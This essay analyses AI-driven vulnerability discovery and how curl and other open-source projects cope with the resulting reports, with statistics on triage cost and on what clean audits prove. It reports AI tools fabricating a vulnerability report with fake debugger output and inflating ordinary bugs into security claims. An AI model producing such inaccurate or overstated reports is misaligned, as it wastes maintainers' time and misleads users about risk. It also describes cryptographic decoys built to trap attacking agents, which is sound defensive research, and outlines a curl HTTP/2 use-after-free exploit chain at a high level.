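The share of proofs of vulnerability that led to proofs of exploitability varied widely between projects. In the operating system FreeBSD, 180 proofs of vulnerability led to only 3 proofs of exploitability. In vLLM, which runs language models, 56 led to 49. Perhaps most of the FreeBSD flaws are useless to an attacker, or perhaps the agent wasn't good enough to exploit them. We can't tell which from these numbers, because a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed.

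An accepted proof still depends on the test installation. Antiproof uses AI agents to work out from the documentation how people deploy each program and which inputs an attacker controls. The researchers reviewed the installations by hand, which is far less work than reviewing thousands of candidates, but a wrong assumption about an installation would affect every proof that relies on it. Antiproof also counts crashing a service as a capability. Microsoft and curl judge crashes differently, so equally valid proofs of a crash could lead to opposite verdicts.

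### The cost of finding a reproducer

Someone who receives a finished reproducer can confirm a flaw with little effort, but creating one can take a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 300 runs in which the model Qwen3.8-Flash searched open-source projects for flaws. Verifying suspicions took 73.8% of the time and forming them took 7.3%. The 73.8% is an upper bound because the researchers counted doubtful steps as verification. They also relied on the same model to label the steps. On average, verifying one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming one. The agents formed 9,551 suspicions, started to verify 7,301 and gave up on 4,576 of those without reaching a conclusion.

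The researchers then asked whether a defender could use this by adding harmless code that looks vulnerable. Each decoy follows a pattern from a real CVE, in which outside input leads to a dangerous operation. A condition that no input can meet blocks the operation, but only the defender can easily prove that it can't be met.

For example, no whole number has a square that leaves remainder 6 when divided by 77. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can prove this quickly, because such a square would also leave remainder 6 when divided by 7, and squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. The decoys replace 77 with a number of more than 600 digits, and only the defender knows its two prime factors. Without being told the factors, the best known way to tell whether such a square exists is to find them, which is infeasible for numbers of that size. The defender therefore has a short proof that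 the dangerous operation is unreachable, while the agent can try inputs forever without learning whether the next one will work.

The team put five decoys into each of 70 test versions of 33 projects and gave five models up to three hours per version. The agents found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws than they did without decoys. Warning them that there might be decoys helped only partly. Warned agents still found 37.2% fewer flaws in code with decoys than in code without them, and they found fewer flaws in the decoy-free code than unwarned agents did. In one run, the agent wrote that it suspected a red herring but kept returning to the decoy and submitted five inputs, none of which worked.

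The experiment shows that verification limits what an agent can find on a fixed budget. It is less clear that decoys would be a good defence. The researchers tested a general warning but did not test an attacker with a tool built to recognise this kind of condition. The decoys made the source code 13.8% larger, and they would also waste honest auditors' time unless the defender gave them the factors.

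### Forty-five findings with reproducers

In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers accepted five. These findings are a good test of how much a reproducer settles, because each came with one. Many also included a suggested patch. Anthropic's analysis had rated one finding Medium and 44 Low. According to Stenberg's post on daniel.haxx.se, the maintainers accepted the Medium finding but lowered it to Low.

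Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but 36 (80%) described ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received described ordinary bugs. Stenberg concluded that the scanner's findings were of high quality but that it far too often labeled them vulnerabilities.

Part of the difference comes from curl's recently raised threshold for a Low rating. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a few months earlier, with the same code and reproducers. Stenberg doesn't say how many.

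Stenberg also notes that AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. That is a good reason to give an ordinary bug low priority, but a weaker reason to do the same for a security bug, because an attacker can deliberately create conditions that users never meet. The maintainers therefore have to ask who could create those conditions and what they would gain.

The four findings that were simply wrong also had reproducers. A reproducer can show what a program does, but someone has to know what the program should do. One of the four objected to something curl handled correctly and recommended an inferior way of handling it.

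A script that gets a planted password out of `echo` would prove that the flaw is real and that a stranger can read another user's data on that test server. People would still have to judge whether real servers are set up the same way, whether the project means to resist such an attacker and how urgent the repair is. Maintainers can get these questions wrong. Shakevsky and colleagues warn that projects sometimes dismiss a flaw as out of scope while attackers are already using it.

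## What do false and inflated AI reports cost maintainers, and what has reduced the cost?

Somebody has to answer those questions for every report, including the worthless ones. In open source, that person is usually a maintainer who didn't ask for the report and may not be paid to read it. The curl project is the best-documented case because Stenberg has been writing about its security reports since the first AI-made ones arrived.

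### From invented flaws to a flood of real ones

The curl project started its bug bounty in 2019 and paid from $500 for a Low-severity vulnerability to $10,000 for a Critical one. By July 2025 it had paid a little over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each. The money also attracted people who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. In January 2024, Stenberg wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that the rate of such worthless reports had never been a big problem. It became a big problem with language models, which can turn a baseless suspicion into a report that looks like careful work.

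In May 2025, for example, someone reported an attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol behind the web. The report included a reproducer and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. According to Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026), Stenberg told a conference audience that he had wasted far too much time on the report.

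In the first half of 2025, curl received about two security reports a week. Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% were *AI slop*, fluent but baseless text, and only about 5% described genuine vulnerabilities. He estimated that one report in six was genuine before AI, and one in 20 or 30 by early 2026. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub.

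Fewer reports came in during the following weeks, though some were still slop, as Stenberg noted in his weekly email of 12 February 2026. The GitHub system turned out to lack features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports. Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026) that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

By late April 2026, curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, the team was confirming 15 to 16% of them, and slop was no longer a problem. Stenberg called this *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). His weekly email of 11 April 2026 describes a typical week, with seven reports and one confirmed vulnerability. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them, and he wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had expressed concern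 about his working hours for the first time.

Curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. In October they shipped a release that fixed 22 vulnerabilities, one of them rated High. Later that month they began handling Low and Medium reports in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg described this change as part of a survival strategy and said more steps might follow.

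### Four kinds of costly report

A fabricated report describes something that doesn't exist, such as a memory-handling bug in `echo_decode`, a function the imaginary server doesn't have. That report is easy to reject, but most are harder. Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, point out that people who triage reports used to treat clear, well-organised writing as a sign of careful analysis. Such writing is no longer evidence of that, so they have to check the reasoning itself.

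Other reports are true but have nothing to do with security. For example, the repaired `echo` returns nothing when a client gets the length wrong, instead of sending an error message. Someone could fairly report this as a bug, but an attacker gains nothing from it. Many reports to curl in 2026 have been of this kind, including several that only revealed unclear documentation. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The team spent some hours on them and accepted one. Three of the others were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and the last was an ordinary bug. A bug takes more time to handle when it is reported as a vulnerability, because several people then have to work out what an attacker could do with it.

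Duplicates have become common because many people run the same tools on the same code. Ten people could run the same model on the original `echo` and report the same missing check under ten different titles. A maintainer has to read each report far enough to see that the cause is the same. Private reporting makes this worse because reporters can't see each other's reports. Ding and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a language model reports a flaw that developers fixed years ago without announcing it. Such a flaw has no CVE, so searching the catalogue won't find it.

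The most awkward reports describe real security problems that hardly matter. AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Often no real application would use that combination, or the problem would occur every time, so any developer would notice it at once. If the risk is small enough, the curl team ranks the problem below Low severity and treats it as an ordinary bug, as Stenberg explained in *a CVE dispute* (2026). Problems ranked Low or higher get a CVE and an advisory, and everyone who ships or uses curl then has to decide whether to act on them.

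### Why maintainers read them anyway

A maintainer can't tell which reports matter without reading them. The October release of curl came out a few weeks early because one of the hundreds of reports that year described a serious flaw. Some curl developers also sell support for curl, so they owe their customers secure releases.

The CVE system also puts pressure on maintainers. The curl team discussed dismissing all vulnerabilities rated Low, but a reporter whose vulnerability gets no CVE number can appeal, and another organisation will then assign one. The rules also require organisations that assign CVE numbers to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours.

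Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers have much less obligation to attend to vulnerability reports than they used to. Valsorda once led the security team of the programming language Go and taught new members that they could ignore any contribution except a vulnerability report. Reporters earned that exception by offering rare insight and by keeping the vulnerability secret until a fix was ready. But Valsorda says language models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and anyone can run them, including maintainers and attackers. The ability to tell which findings are real is now scarce, and a stranger can't supply it because maintainers have no reason to trust the stranger's judgement. Sorting through a security inbox is therefore about as productive for maintainers as sorting through the output of their own model.

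This is a good argument against giving strangers special treatment, but a weaker one for leaving their reports unread. If attackers can find the same flaws, ignoring a true report is more dangerous than before. Maintainers who ignored these reports would have to run the models themselves and find time to deal with the results. Valsorda accepts this, and wants projects to make AI analysis a routine part of their automatic checks.

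When the project stopped reading reports in July, Stenberg reported that only one person tried to get around the pause, by private email, and he ignored the message. No emergency came up, and no company bought a support contract to keep access to the team. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to work they had been neglecting. Stenberg said it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the pause, but he would be surprised if they had. A month without an emergency is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that Herley's fifteen years with a short password were.

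### What one confirmed vulnerability costs

Suppose a project receives N reports, spends h hours on each and confirms a share p of them as vulnerabilities. It spends N × h hours and ends up with N × p vulnerabilities. The number of reports cancels out:

triage hours per confirmed vulnerability = hours per report ÷ confirmation rate, or h ÷ p

Stenberg gave rough figures for h in July 2025. Each report took three or four members of the seven-person team between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The table uses 3 hours (for example, three people spending an hour each) and 10 hours for a report that is harder to assess.

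| Confirmation rate | Reports per confirmed vulnerability | Triage hours at 3 hours per report | Triage hours at 10 hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| 11% | 9 | 27 | 91 |
| 16% | 6 | 19 | 63 |

Roughly 5% of the reports curl received in mid-2025 identified real vulnerabilities, compared with 16% in April 2026. Curl accepted about 11% of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. If each report takes 3 hours to review, raising the rate from 5% to 11% saves 33 hours per vulnerability, and raising it from 11% to 16% saves only 8 or 9 more.

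The saving disappears if reports also take much longer to assess, and assessment times do seem to be rising. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides of an October talk, Stenberg (2026) said that each issue takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer. Maintainers can reject a fabricated report once they find one false statement, but they have to assess a detailed and mostly correct one in full. A rise in the confirmation rate from 5% to 16% offsets a 3.2-fold rise in hours per report. If hours per report rise by more than that, each confirmed vulnerability takes more triage time than it did when slop was at its worst.

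The formula also leaves out the volume of reports, which is what wears maintainers out. At 3 hours each, two reports a week take 6 hours and seven take 21; at 10 hours each, seven take 70. Some members of the curl team may have only three hours a week for the project. The time spent per vulnerability can therefore fall by two thirds while the total workload more than triples, which is probably close to what happened at curl between mid-2025 and May 2026.

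*Open source was not ready for AI-speed contributions*, a developer's essay, points out that good reports still need discussion, patches, releases and advisories after triage. This work grows with the number of true reports, so maintainers have more of it as report quality improves.

The formula is too harsh, though, because it treats reports of ordinary bugs as worthless. If 16% of the reports to curl described vulnerabilities, adding the 43% that described ordinary bugs means 59% led to some improvement. At 3 hours per report, each improvement took about 5 hours of triage. The project might still have preferred to get the 43% as plain bug reports, without the urgency.

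Stenberg's slides quote a larger example from Contrast Security, a vendor of application security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The vendor calculated that having an engineer review them, at half an hour each, would cost $128,000. That is 1,780 hours of work, nearly a working year for one person, and implies a rate of about $72 an hour.

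The example is less alarming than it looks. The half hour seems to be an assumption, and the quotation doesn't include the number of true findings. If 5% were vulnerabilities, the company would get 178 for about $720 each, and if 16% were, it would get 570 for about $225 each. Both figures are below curl's average bounty of $1,100. The company could also start with the 1,000 findings that the scan rated as high severity, which would cost about $36,000 to review. A vendor in this market benefits from making a cheap AI scan look expensive, and a large total makes it look more expensive than a cost per vulnerability would.

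At the same hourly rate, though, the 60 hours that curl's maintainers may have spent per vulnerability in mid-2025 were worth about $4,300, nearly four times the average reward for finding one.

### Is the slop gone or growing?

Stenberg has said since April 2026 that slop reports have practically disappeared from curl, but two news items in October 2026 seemed to show that slop was getting worse.

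Since 2022, Google has paid people for reporting vulnerabilities in its own open-source software, including Go. It stopped accepting new reports through that bounty on 1 October 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen significantly and that "the vast majority" were not valid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Earlier reports are unaffected, and a separate programme may still accept some new reports about Google Cloud. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

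A "not valid" report can be true but harmless. In April 2026 about 84% of the reports to curl were not valid vulnerabilities either, but Stenberg described their quality as high. The explanation Markovic quotes doesn't separate fabricated reports from true but harmless ones, so Google's experience may be closer to curl's than the headline suggests. Payment may account for the rest of the difference, since Google was still offering money, which gave people a reason to submit unchecked results.

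Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents considered about a quarter of submissions low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry. But the survey question was about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, while Stenberg was talking about vulnerability reports. The category also combines bad code with AI-made code, some of which may be good. Zorz mentions curl as an example of how the problem can ease.

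Some of the remaining disagreement is due to timing. In March 2026, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, while some were now getting hundreds at once (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). He said many of the senders couldn't answer questions about the flaws they claimed to have found. Curl's reports began to improve that same month.

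When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from 27 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said they were also seeing more and better reports. He called the poll unscientific, and projects with a different experience may not have answered. *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*, a brief summary of a press article, reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, also saw less slop and more valid reports, and worried that smaller teams might not cope with the volume.

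Fabricated vulnerability reports probably became rare at many well-known projects in the spring of 2026, but the total number of reports kept growing, as did the number of published vulnerabilities. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from a Linux Foundation project, cites a count of 88,601 new CVEs by 29 October 2026, up 125% from the same date in 2025.

### Paying nothing and letting fewer people in

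Stenberg ended the bounty hoping to remove the incentive for made-up reports, but it is hard to say how well this worked. Reports fell substantially in February, but the project had changed platforms on the day the bounty ended, and some reporters may not have known where to go. By April, reports were arriving faster than ever without any rewards, so money clearly wasn't the only motive. At Stenberg's talk, someone from a project that had never paid for reports described a 600% increase.

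The quality of the reports improved after the bounty ended. But the kernel and other projects saw a similar improvement at about the same time, so better AI models probably explain much of it. Google's trouble suggests that money still matters too. Ending bounties also takes income from independent researchers who lived partly on them, while people paid by AI companies to search for flaws lose nothing.

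Attempts to keep out particular people have mostly failed. The curl project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. HackerOne lowers the reputation of users who send invalid reports, but new users have no reputation to lose, and banned users can open another account. Public shaming worked to some degree, but it is hard on honest beginners. Stenberg believes that many people who send slop think they are helping.

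In February 2026, Stenberg wished for a platform that could limit how many reports a person may send and set a minimum account age. Such limits might reduce the number of reports, but they would also delay someone who has just found a first serious flaw. There is no good evidence yet on how much work either rule would save maintainers.

Several people have proposed charging a fee to report a vulnerability. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one confirmed. Reporters would break even if half their reports were confirmed. At curl's confirmation rate of 16%, the average reporter would lose $6.80 per report, even though most of these reports are careful work. This would be hardest on people with little money. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and found it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone.

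### Asking more of the reporter

Another approach is to reject any report without a reproducer. *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, a personal blog post, predicts that this would cut the share of slop by a factor of ten, but gives no data. The rule should help against fabricated reports, as long as maintainers run the reproducer on their own copy of the program. If they only look at it, they may accept something like the fake debugger output from 2025 or one of the imitation programs that AI agents built in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

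Requiring a reproducer does much less to filter out the other three kinds of report, since duplicates, ordinary bugs and trivial vulnerabilities can all have a working one, as the findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl showed. Reproducers have also become a poor test of effort, because building one used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work and now may take a prompt or two. Someone with a good AI subscription can therefore easily meet the requirement. It could exclude a careful reader who notices a missing check in `echo` but doesn't know how to trigger the bug.

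Projects could also ask reporters to supply the fix. Google now points researchers to a programme that pays for completed security improvements to its open-source projects. How much time this saves depends on whether a project spends more of its time assessing reports or fixing flaws. At curl, assessing a report takes most of the effort, and the fix is usually quick once the team understands the problem. A maintainer of Netty, a library for building network software, however, says that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on maintainers' limited time.

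Both views can be right, because the Netty maintainer was in a pilot where other people had already checked the reports, so most of the remaining work was repair. When nobody has checked the reports, a proposed patch gives maintainers more to review, since they have to decide whether it is correct and whether the project wants it. In early 2026, Stenberg thought that AI-written patches were never good enough.

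### Sorting reports before maintainers see them

Many maintainers already use AI to manage the volume of submissions. In the Linux Foundation survey, three in four used AI tools to help vet incoming code, usually to summarise a change or look for errors in its logic. The survey did not measure how much time this saves or how often the tools are wrong.

An AI filter for vulnerability reports can be unreliable because AI tools often misjudge whether a bug matters for security, the question that takes up maintainers' time at curl. A filter that requires proof can also reject real flaws, as Zhao and colleagues' stricter system did with about a third of the true reports. Such a filter would save maintainers time but leave their users at risk from the flaws it rejected. Ding and colleagues recommend mechanically checking a report's claims rather than trying to detect whether an AI wrote it, because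 AI authorship doesn't show whether the report is correct.

GitHub and Microsoft tried a more expensive approach, in which experts checked findings first. The pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe covered AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a fix. The maintainers privately received the 99 reports that were left. These details come from a Taiwanese news article, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

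By 15 November 2026 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release. Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the findings it had reported by early November. Comparing the two rates isn't a fair test, because the pilot's six projects all belonged to a funding programme run by GitHub and had agreed to take part, and the two sets of findings differ in age and severity. The figures don't show how many of the other 44 reports the maintainers rejected and how many were still waiting.

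Maintainers still save time. ImageMagick's maintainers said that it used to take them between 30 minutes and an hour to read and understand a security report. At that rate, the six projects would have needed 500 to 1,000 hours to read every thousand raw findings, not counting repairs.

Microsoft took over much of that work. Its researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks, or 12 days for all six projects. That is about an hour of work per report if one person checked each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers did. Microsoft can manage either amount for six projects. But Anthropic alone has sent findings to 680 projects, and at two days each, one such team would need more than five years to check them.

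Most projects couldn't pay for such a team themselves. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used projects, took in about $2.4 million in 2024. Whoever pays also decides which projects get help, and popular ones are likely to come first.

Maintainers still have to use their own judgement when experts have checked the findings. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week examining curl, apparently with OpenAI's models, and delivered a list of 22 issues of varying severity. In his weekly email of 12 June, Stenberg mentioned one that the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

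### Working in public

The curl project's latest remedy is to handle Low- and Medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg does not expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share it. He also wants public handling to improve the fixes. Whenever curl announces new vulnerabilities, many researchers immediately use AI tools to look for gaps in the fixes and similar mistakes in nearby code, and he would rather they did this before the release.

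Openness should also reduce duplicates, because reporters can check existing issues first. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the Linux kernel has also moved to a public channel, and the blog post recommends this for the same reason. Honest newcomers may benefit most because they can see how experienced people judge a report, though they also make their first mistakes in public.

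The main risk is to users, because attackers can read a public report before most security tools pick up the vulnerability. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Stenberg explains that a vulnerability may be visible in curl's repositories several weeks before those tools pick it up and the official CVE entry appears. He accepts this risk for flaws rated below High, which made up over 90% of submissions in recent years. He considers it unlikely that someone will post a more serious flaw publicly by mistake, since researchers almost never understate their findings.

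## What does an AI audit that finds nothing tell you?

Few projects have had as many AI security audits as curl, and in August 2026 some of them found nothing. Curl publishes the version in which each vulnerability first appeared, so anyone can check what those audits missed.

### Curl's empty list

The May scan with Anthropic's Mythos model covered 178,000 lines of C in curl's library and command-line tool. According to the plan at the start of the scan's log, *curl security review log* (2026), flaws were unlikely in the most heavily tested parts, such as the core code for TLS, the encryption behind https addresses. The plan gave priority to recent changes, obscure protocols and error handling. By the end, the log also listed HTTP/2, connection reuse and the certificate checks for every TLS library that curl supports as covered. The maintainers accepted one vulnerability from the scan, which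 found no memory-safety vulnerabilities.

Stenberg noted in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that other AI tools had already led to two to three hundred bug fixes, so new flaws were slowly getting harder to find. He wanted to repeat such scans until the tools "truly stop finding new problems". According to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI code audits, his post prompted a wave of research by others. The June release of curl then fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities.

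By late August the tools seemed to have stopped finding problems. Stenberg's weekly email of 23 August mentioned only a few reports and no newly confirmed vulnerabilities. The next day he posted that Mythos "says it can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security "shows an empty list". AISLE then ran its own system on curl and sent 29 reports. Within days the maintainers accepted six as vulnerabilities, all of Low severity, as Fort (2026) recounts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. By AISLE's count, one of the other 23 was a false positive and the rest were ordinary bugs. Fort works for AISLE, and the article ends by offering readers a similar audit, but curl's maintainers made the decisions on the six vulnerabilities.

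On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported the High-severity flaw that made curl bring its next release forward. Curl had published only two other High-severity vulnerabilities since 2021, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, 18 of which AISLE had found in a follow-up audit.

AISLE's first six vulnerabilities were already in the code in May. The table in curl's *CVEs* shows that the oldest appeared in version 7.45.0 and the newest in 8.14.0, and the team was working on 8.21.0 at the time of the Mythos scan. The September release also fixed three vulnerabilities that predated the scan and that AISLE hadn't reported, one of them of Medium severity. The High-severity flaw had been in every release since February 2025, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates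 Client-Side Code Execution* (2026). The May scan therefore missed at least ten vulnerabilities, including at least three memory-safety flaws in which curl used memory after freeing it.

AISLE had missed the same flaws earlier, although Fort's headline makes the result look like a victory for one product. AISLE had been reporting problems in curl since 2025, and the curl project had used its tool since February 2026. AISLE credits its later success to improvements made in late summer. Its August analysis of the full code also seems to have missed the High-severity flaw, which Anthropic reported three weeks later. Fort doesn't describe what the August scans with Mythos and Codex Security covered, so the result is a poor basis for ranking the tools. But it does show that several capable tools can stop finding flaws while a serious one remains.

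### How far a clean report should move belief

A clean report is still evidence that a program has no serious flaw, and Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence is. Suppose someone thinks a program is 90% likely to contain a serious flaw, and the audit would report a serious flaw in 80% of the programs that have one. Out of 100 such programs, 90 have a serious flaw. The audit catches 72 of these and gives the other 18 a clean report. The ten programs without a serious flaw also get clean reports, assuming that triage removes any false alarms. Of the 28 programs with clean reports, 18 have a serious flaw, so a program with a clean report is still about 64% likely to have one.

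The calculation is shorter with odds:

odds of a flaw after a clean report = odds before × (chance of a clean report with a flaw ÷ chance of a clean report without one)

Here the odds before the audit are 9 to 1 and the fraction is 0.2 ÷ 1, so the odds afterwards are 1.8 to 1, which is again a probability of 64%.

The same audit is much more reassuring for a program that was less likely to have a serious flaw in the first place. If the probability of a serious flaw was 50% before the audit, a clean report lowers it to 17%. If it was 90%, getting it below 10% requires an audit that catches a serious flaw almost 99% of the time.

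The 80% is hard to obtain. An auditor could estimate it, for instance by planting known flaws and counting how many the tool finds, but someone who receives only a clean report cannot. The prior probability is also a matter of judgement. For a large C program that nobody has examined with modern tools, 90% may well be too low.

Most audits of large programs find something, and the owner then wants to know whether the audit found everything. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a finder catches each with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, two flaws remain after the owner repairs the ones it found, and an attacker may need only one. To have a 90% chance of catching all 20, the finder would have to catch each with a probability of about 99.5%.

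The same finder would almost never report no flaws in this program, because the chance of missing all 20 flaws is 0.1²⁰. So a clean report from a good finder is very strong evidence that a program doesn't have 20 flaws of the kind the finder looks for, but much weaker evidence that it has none.

### Counting runs without a failure

Fuzzing and other automatic tests produce a number that seems to make a clean result more precise, which is how many inputs the program handled without a failure. If each input causes a failure with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5% of the time satisfies

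(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, n random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials the rule gives 1%, and the exact formula gives 0.994%.

The rule is common in medicine, where a small trial may record no cases of a feared side effect. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for early trials of new treatments. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Likewise, a million runs of the original `echo` without a crash mean little unless something checks for bad reads.

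Even with perfect detection, the rule of three requires a huge number of trials for very reliable systems. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two specialists in software reliability, discussed this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). A typical requirement for the computers that control an airliner is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that claim would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

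Littlewood and Strigini also used Bayes' rule to estimate how long a system that has not yet failed will keep running. Someone with no earlier opinion about a system's reliability, after seeing it run for t hours without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. If a server has run for a year without failing, they can reasonably hope for another year, but hardly for a century. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not show that a system meets reliability requirements as strict as those for aircraft.

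Both arguments fail against an attacker, because they depend on future inputs having the same distribution as the test inputs. A million correct answers to honest clients put the original `echo`'s failure rate below three in a million for those clients, but an attacker who knows the six-byte message can send it every time and make the failure rate 100%. Similarly, a server may run for ten years without a failure and then fail on the day somebody discovers a message that triggers one.

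More unusual test inputs help find some flaws. If a tester filled the messages to `echo` with random bytes, most short messages would contain a false length, and AddressSanitizer would soon report an error. But random inputs will almost never trigger a flaw that requires one exact 64-bit value.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses an idea from ecology to estimate the remaining risk from what a fuzzer records besides the number of failures. A biologist who has caught many animals in a forest may want to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to discover. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of animals caught.

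In Böhme's version, each input is an animal, and the path it takes through the program is its species. Suppose a million inputs took 2,000 different paths, and 50 of those paths occurred only once. The chance that the next input takes a new path is then about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. Böhme treats this figure as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability, since most new paths are harmless. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to extrapolate the estimate to inputs the fuzzer has not yet generated, which can help a team decide whether to fuzz for another week.

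The bound holds only if a new vulnerability always shows up as a new species. That condition fails for the original `echo` when paths are the species, because the function has no branches and so honest and dishonest messages take the same path. A fuzzer that counted only that function's paths would record the same species every time, and the estimated chance of discovering anything new would be zero. Counting smaller differences in behaviour as separate species would help, but somebody has to choose which differences to count.

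The estimate also applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer. It can show that the fuzzer has found nearly everything it can, but not what a different fuzzer or someone reading the code would find. Something like this may have happened at curl in August. The lists were empty and few reports were coming in, which showed that the tools and people examining curl at the time had little left to find, but a changed tool produced 29 reports almost at once.

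### When "not found" means "not reached"

*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) similarly argues that when AI bug finders fail to find an exploit, "not found" often just means "not reached".

A large program can run in far too many ways for any tool to explore them all, and the most important flaws tend to lie behind long chains of unusual conditions, such as an error at exactly the wrong moment. A defender searches with a fixed budget of time and computing power and can't risk damaging a live system. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes and learn from every crash or delay. The attacker will often also have the advantage of a stronger model, more hardware or a good idea of where to look. Even code that withstands today's models may not withstand next year's.

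The High-severity flaw in curl fits this description well. Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that an attack starts when someone uploads roughly 135 kilobytes over HTTP/2 to a hostile server. The server stalls the upload, sends part of a response and then cancels the transfer while keeping the connection open. Curl shuts the transfer down but keeps a pointer to the record that describes it, which the application then frees. During the final cleanup, curl downloads more data from the server into the same memory and uses it as though it were the old record. Even then, running code requires detailed knowledge of the victim's system, and a crash is much more likely.

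An honest server has no reason to behave like this, which helps explain why the flaw survived more than a year and a half of use. Gaps in coverage only partly explain why the scans missed it, because a model can read every line of a file without considering the one order of events in which the code fails. The May scan's list of covered areas included HTTP/2. Four of AISLE's six vulnerabilities involve TLS, and the May scan had also covered connection reuse and the certificate checks for all TLS libraries.

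A tool can also notice something suspicious and stop investigating before it reaches a conclusion, as the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often did. If the audit report omits these suspicions, it can look clean even though the tool nearly found a real flaw. So a list of the files examined is weak evidence that the audit would have identified a flaw in them.

Livshits doesn't measure how often "not found" means "not reached", which surely depends on the tool and the program. The paper is mainly about code written by AI, and Livshits proposes enforcing security rules while a model writes the code. That does little for the millions of lines already in use, for which audits are one of the few options.

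### Why repeated audits can still lower the risk

As Livshits argues, an attacker with better tools or more patience may find what an audit missed, but audits can still help against everyone else. Once a project fixes a flaw and users install the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however strong. Many attackers also have access to the same models as defenders. The duplicate reports that maintainers receive show that people with similar tools often find the same flaws, so fixing the flaws an audit finds probably removes many that the next attacker would have found.

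How much a second clean report adds depends on whether the second audit tends to miss the same flaws as the first. For the program that was 90% likely to contain a serious flaw, the table shows how likely the flaw still is after several clean reports. For simplicity, the program has at most one such flaw, and each audit has an 80% chance of catching it. In the middle column, one serious flaw in ten is of a kind that no current tool recognises, and the tools' misses among the rest are independent.

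| Clean reports | Audits miss flaws independently | One flaw in ten escapes every tool | Every audit misses the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
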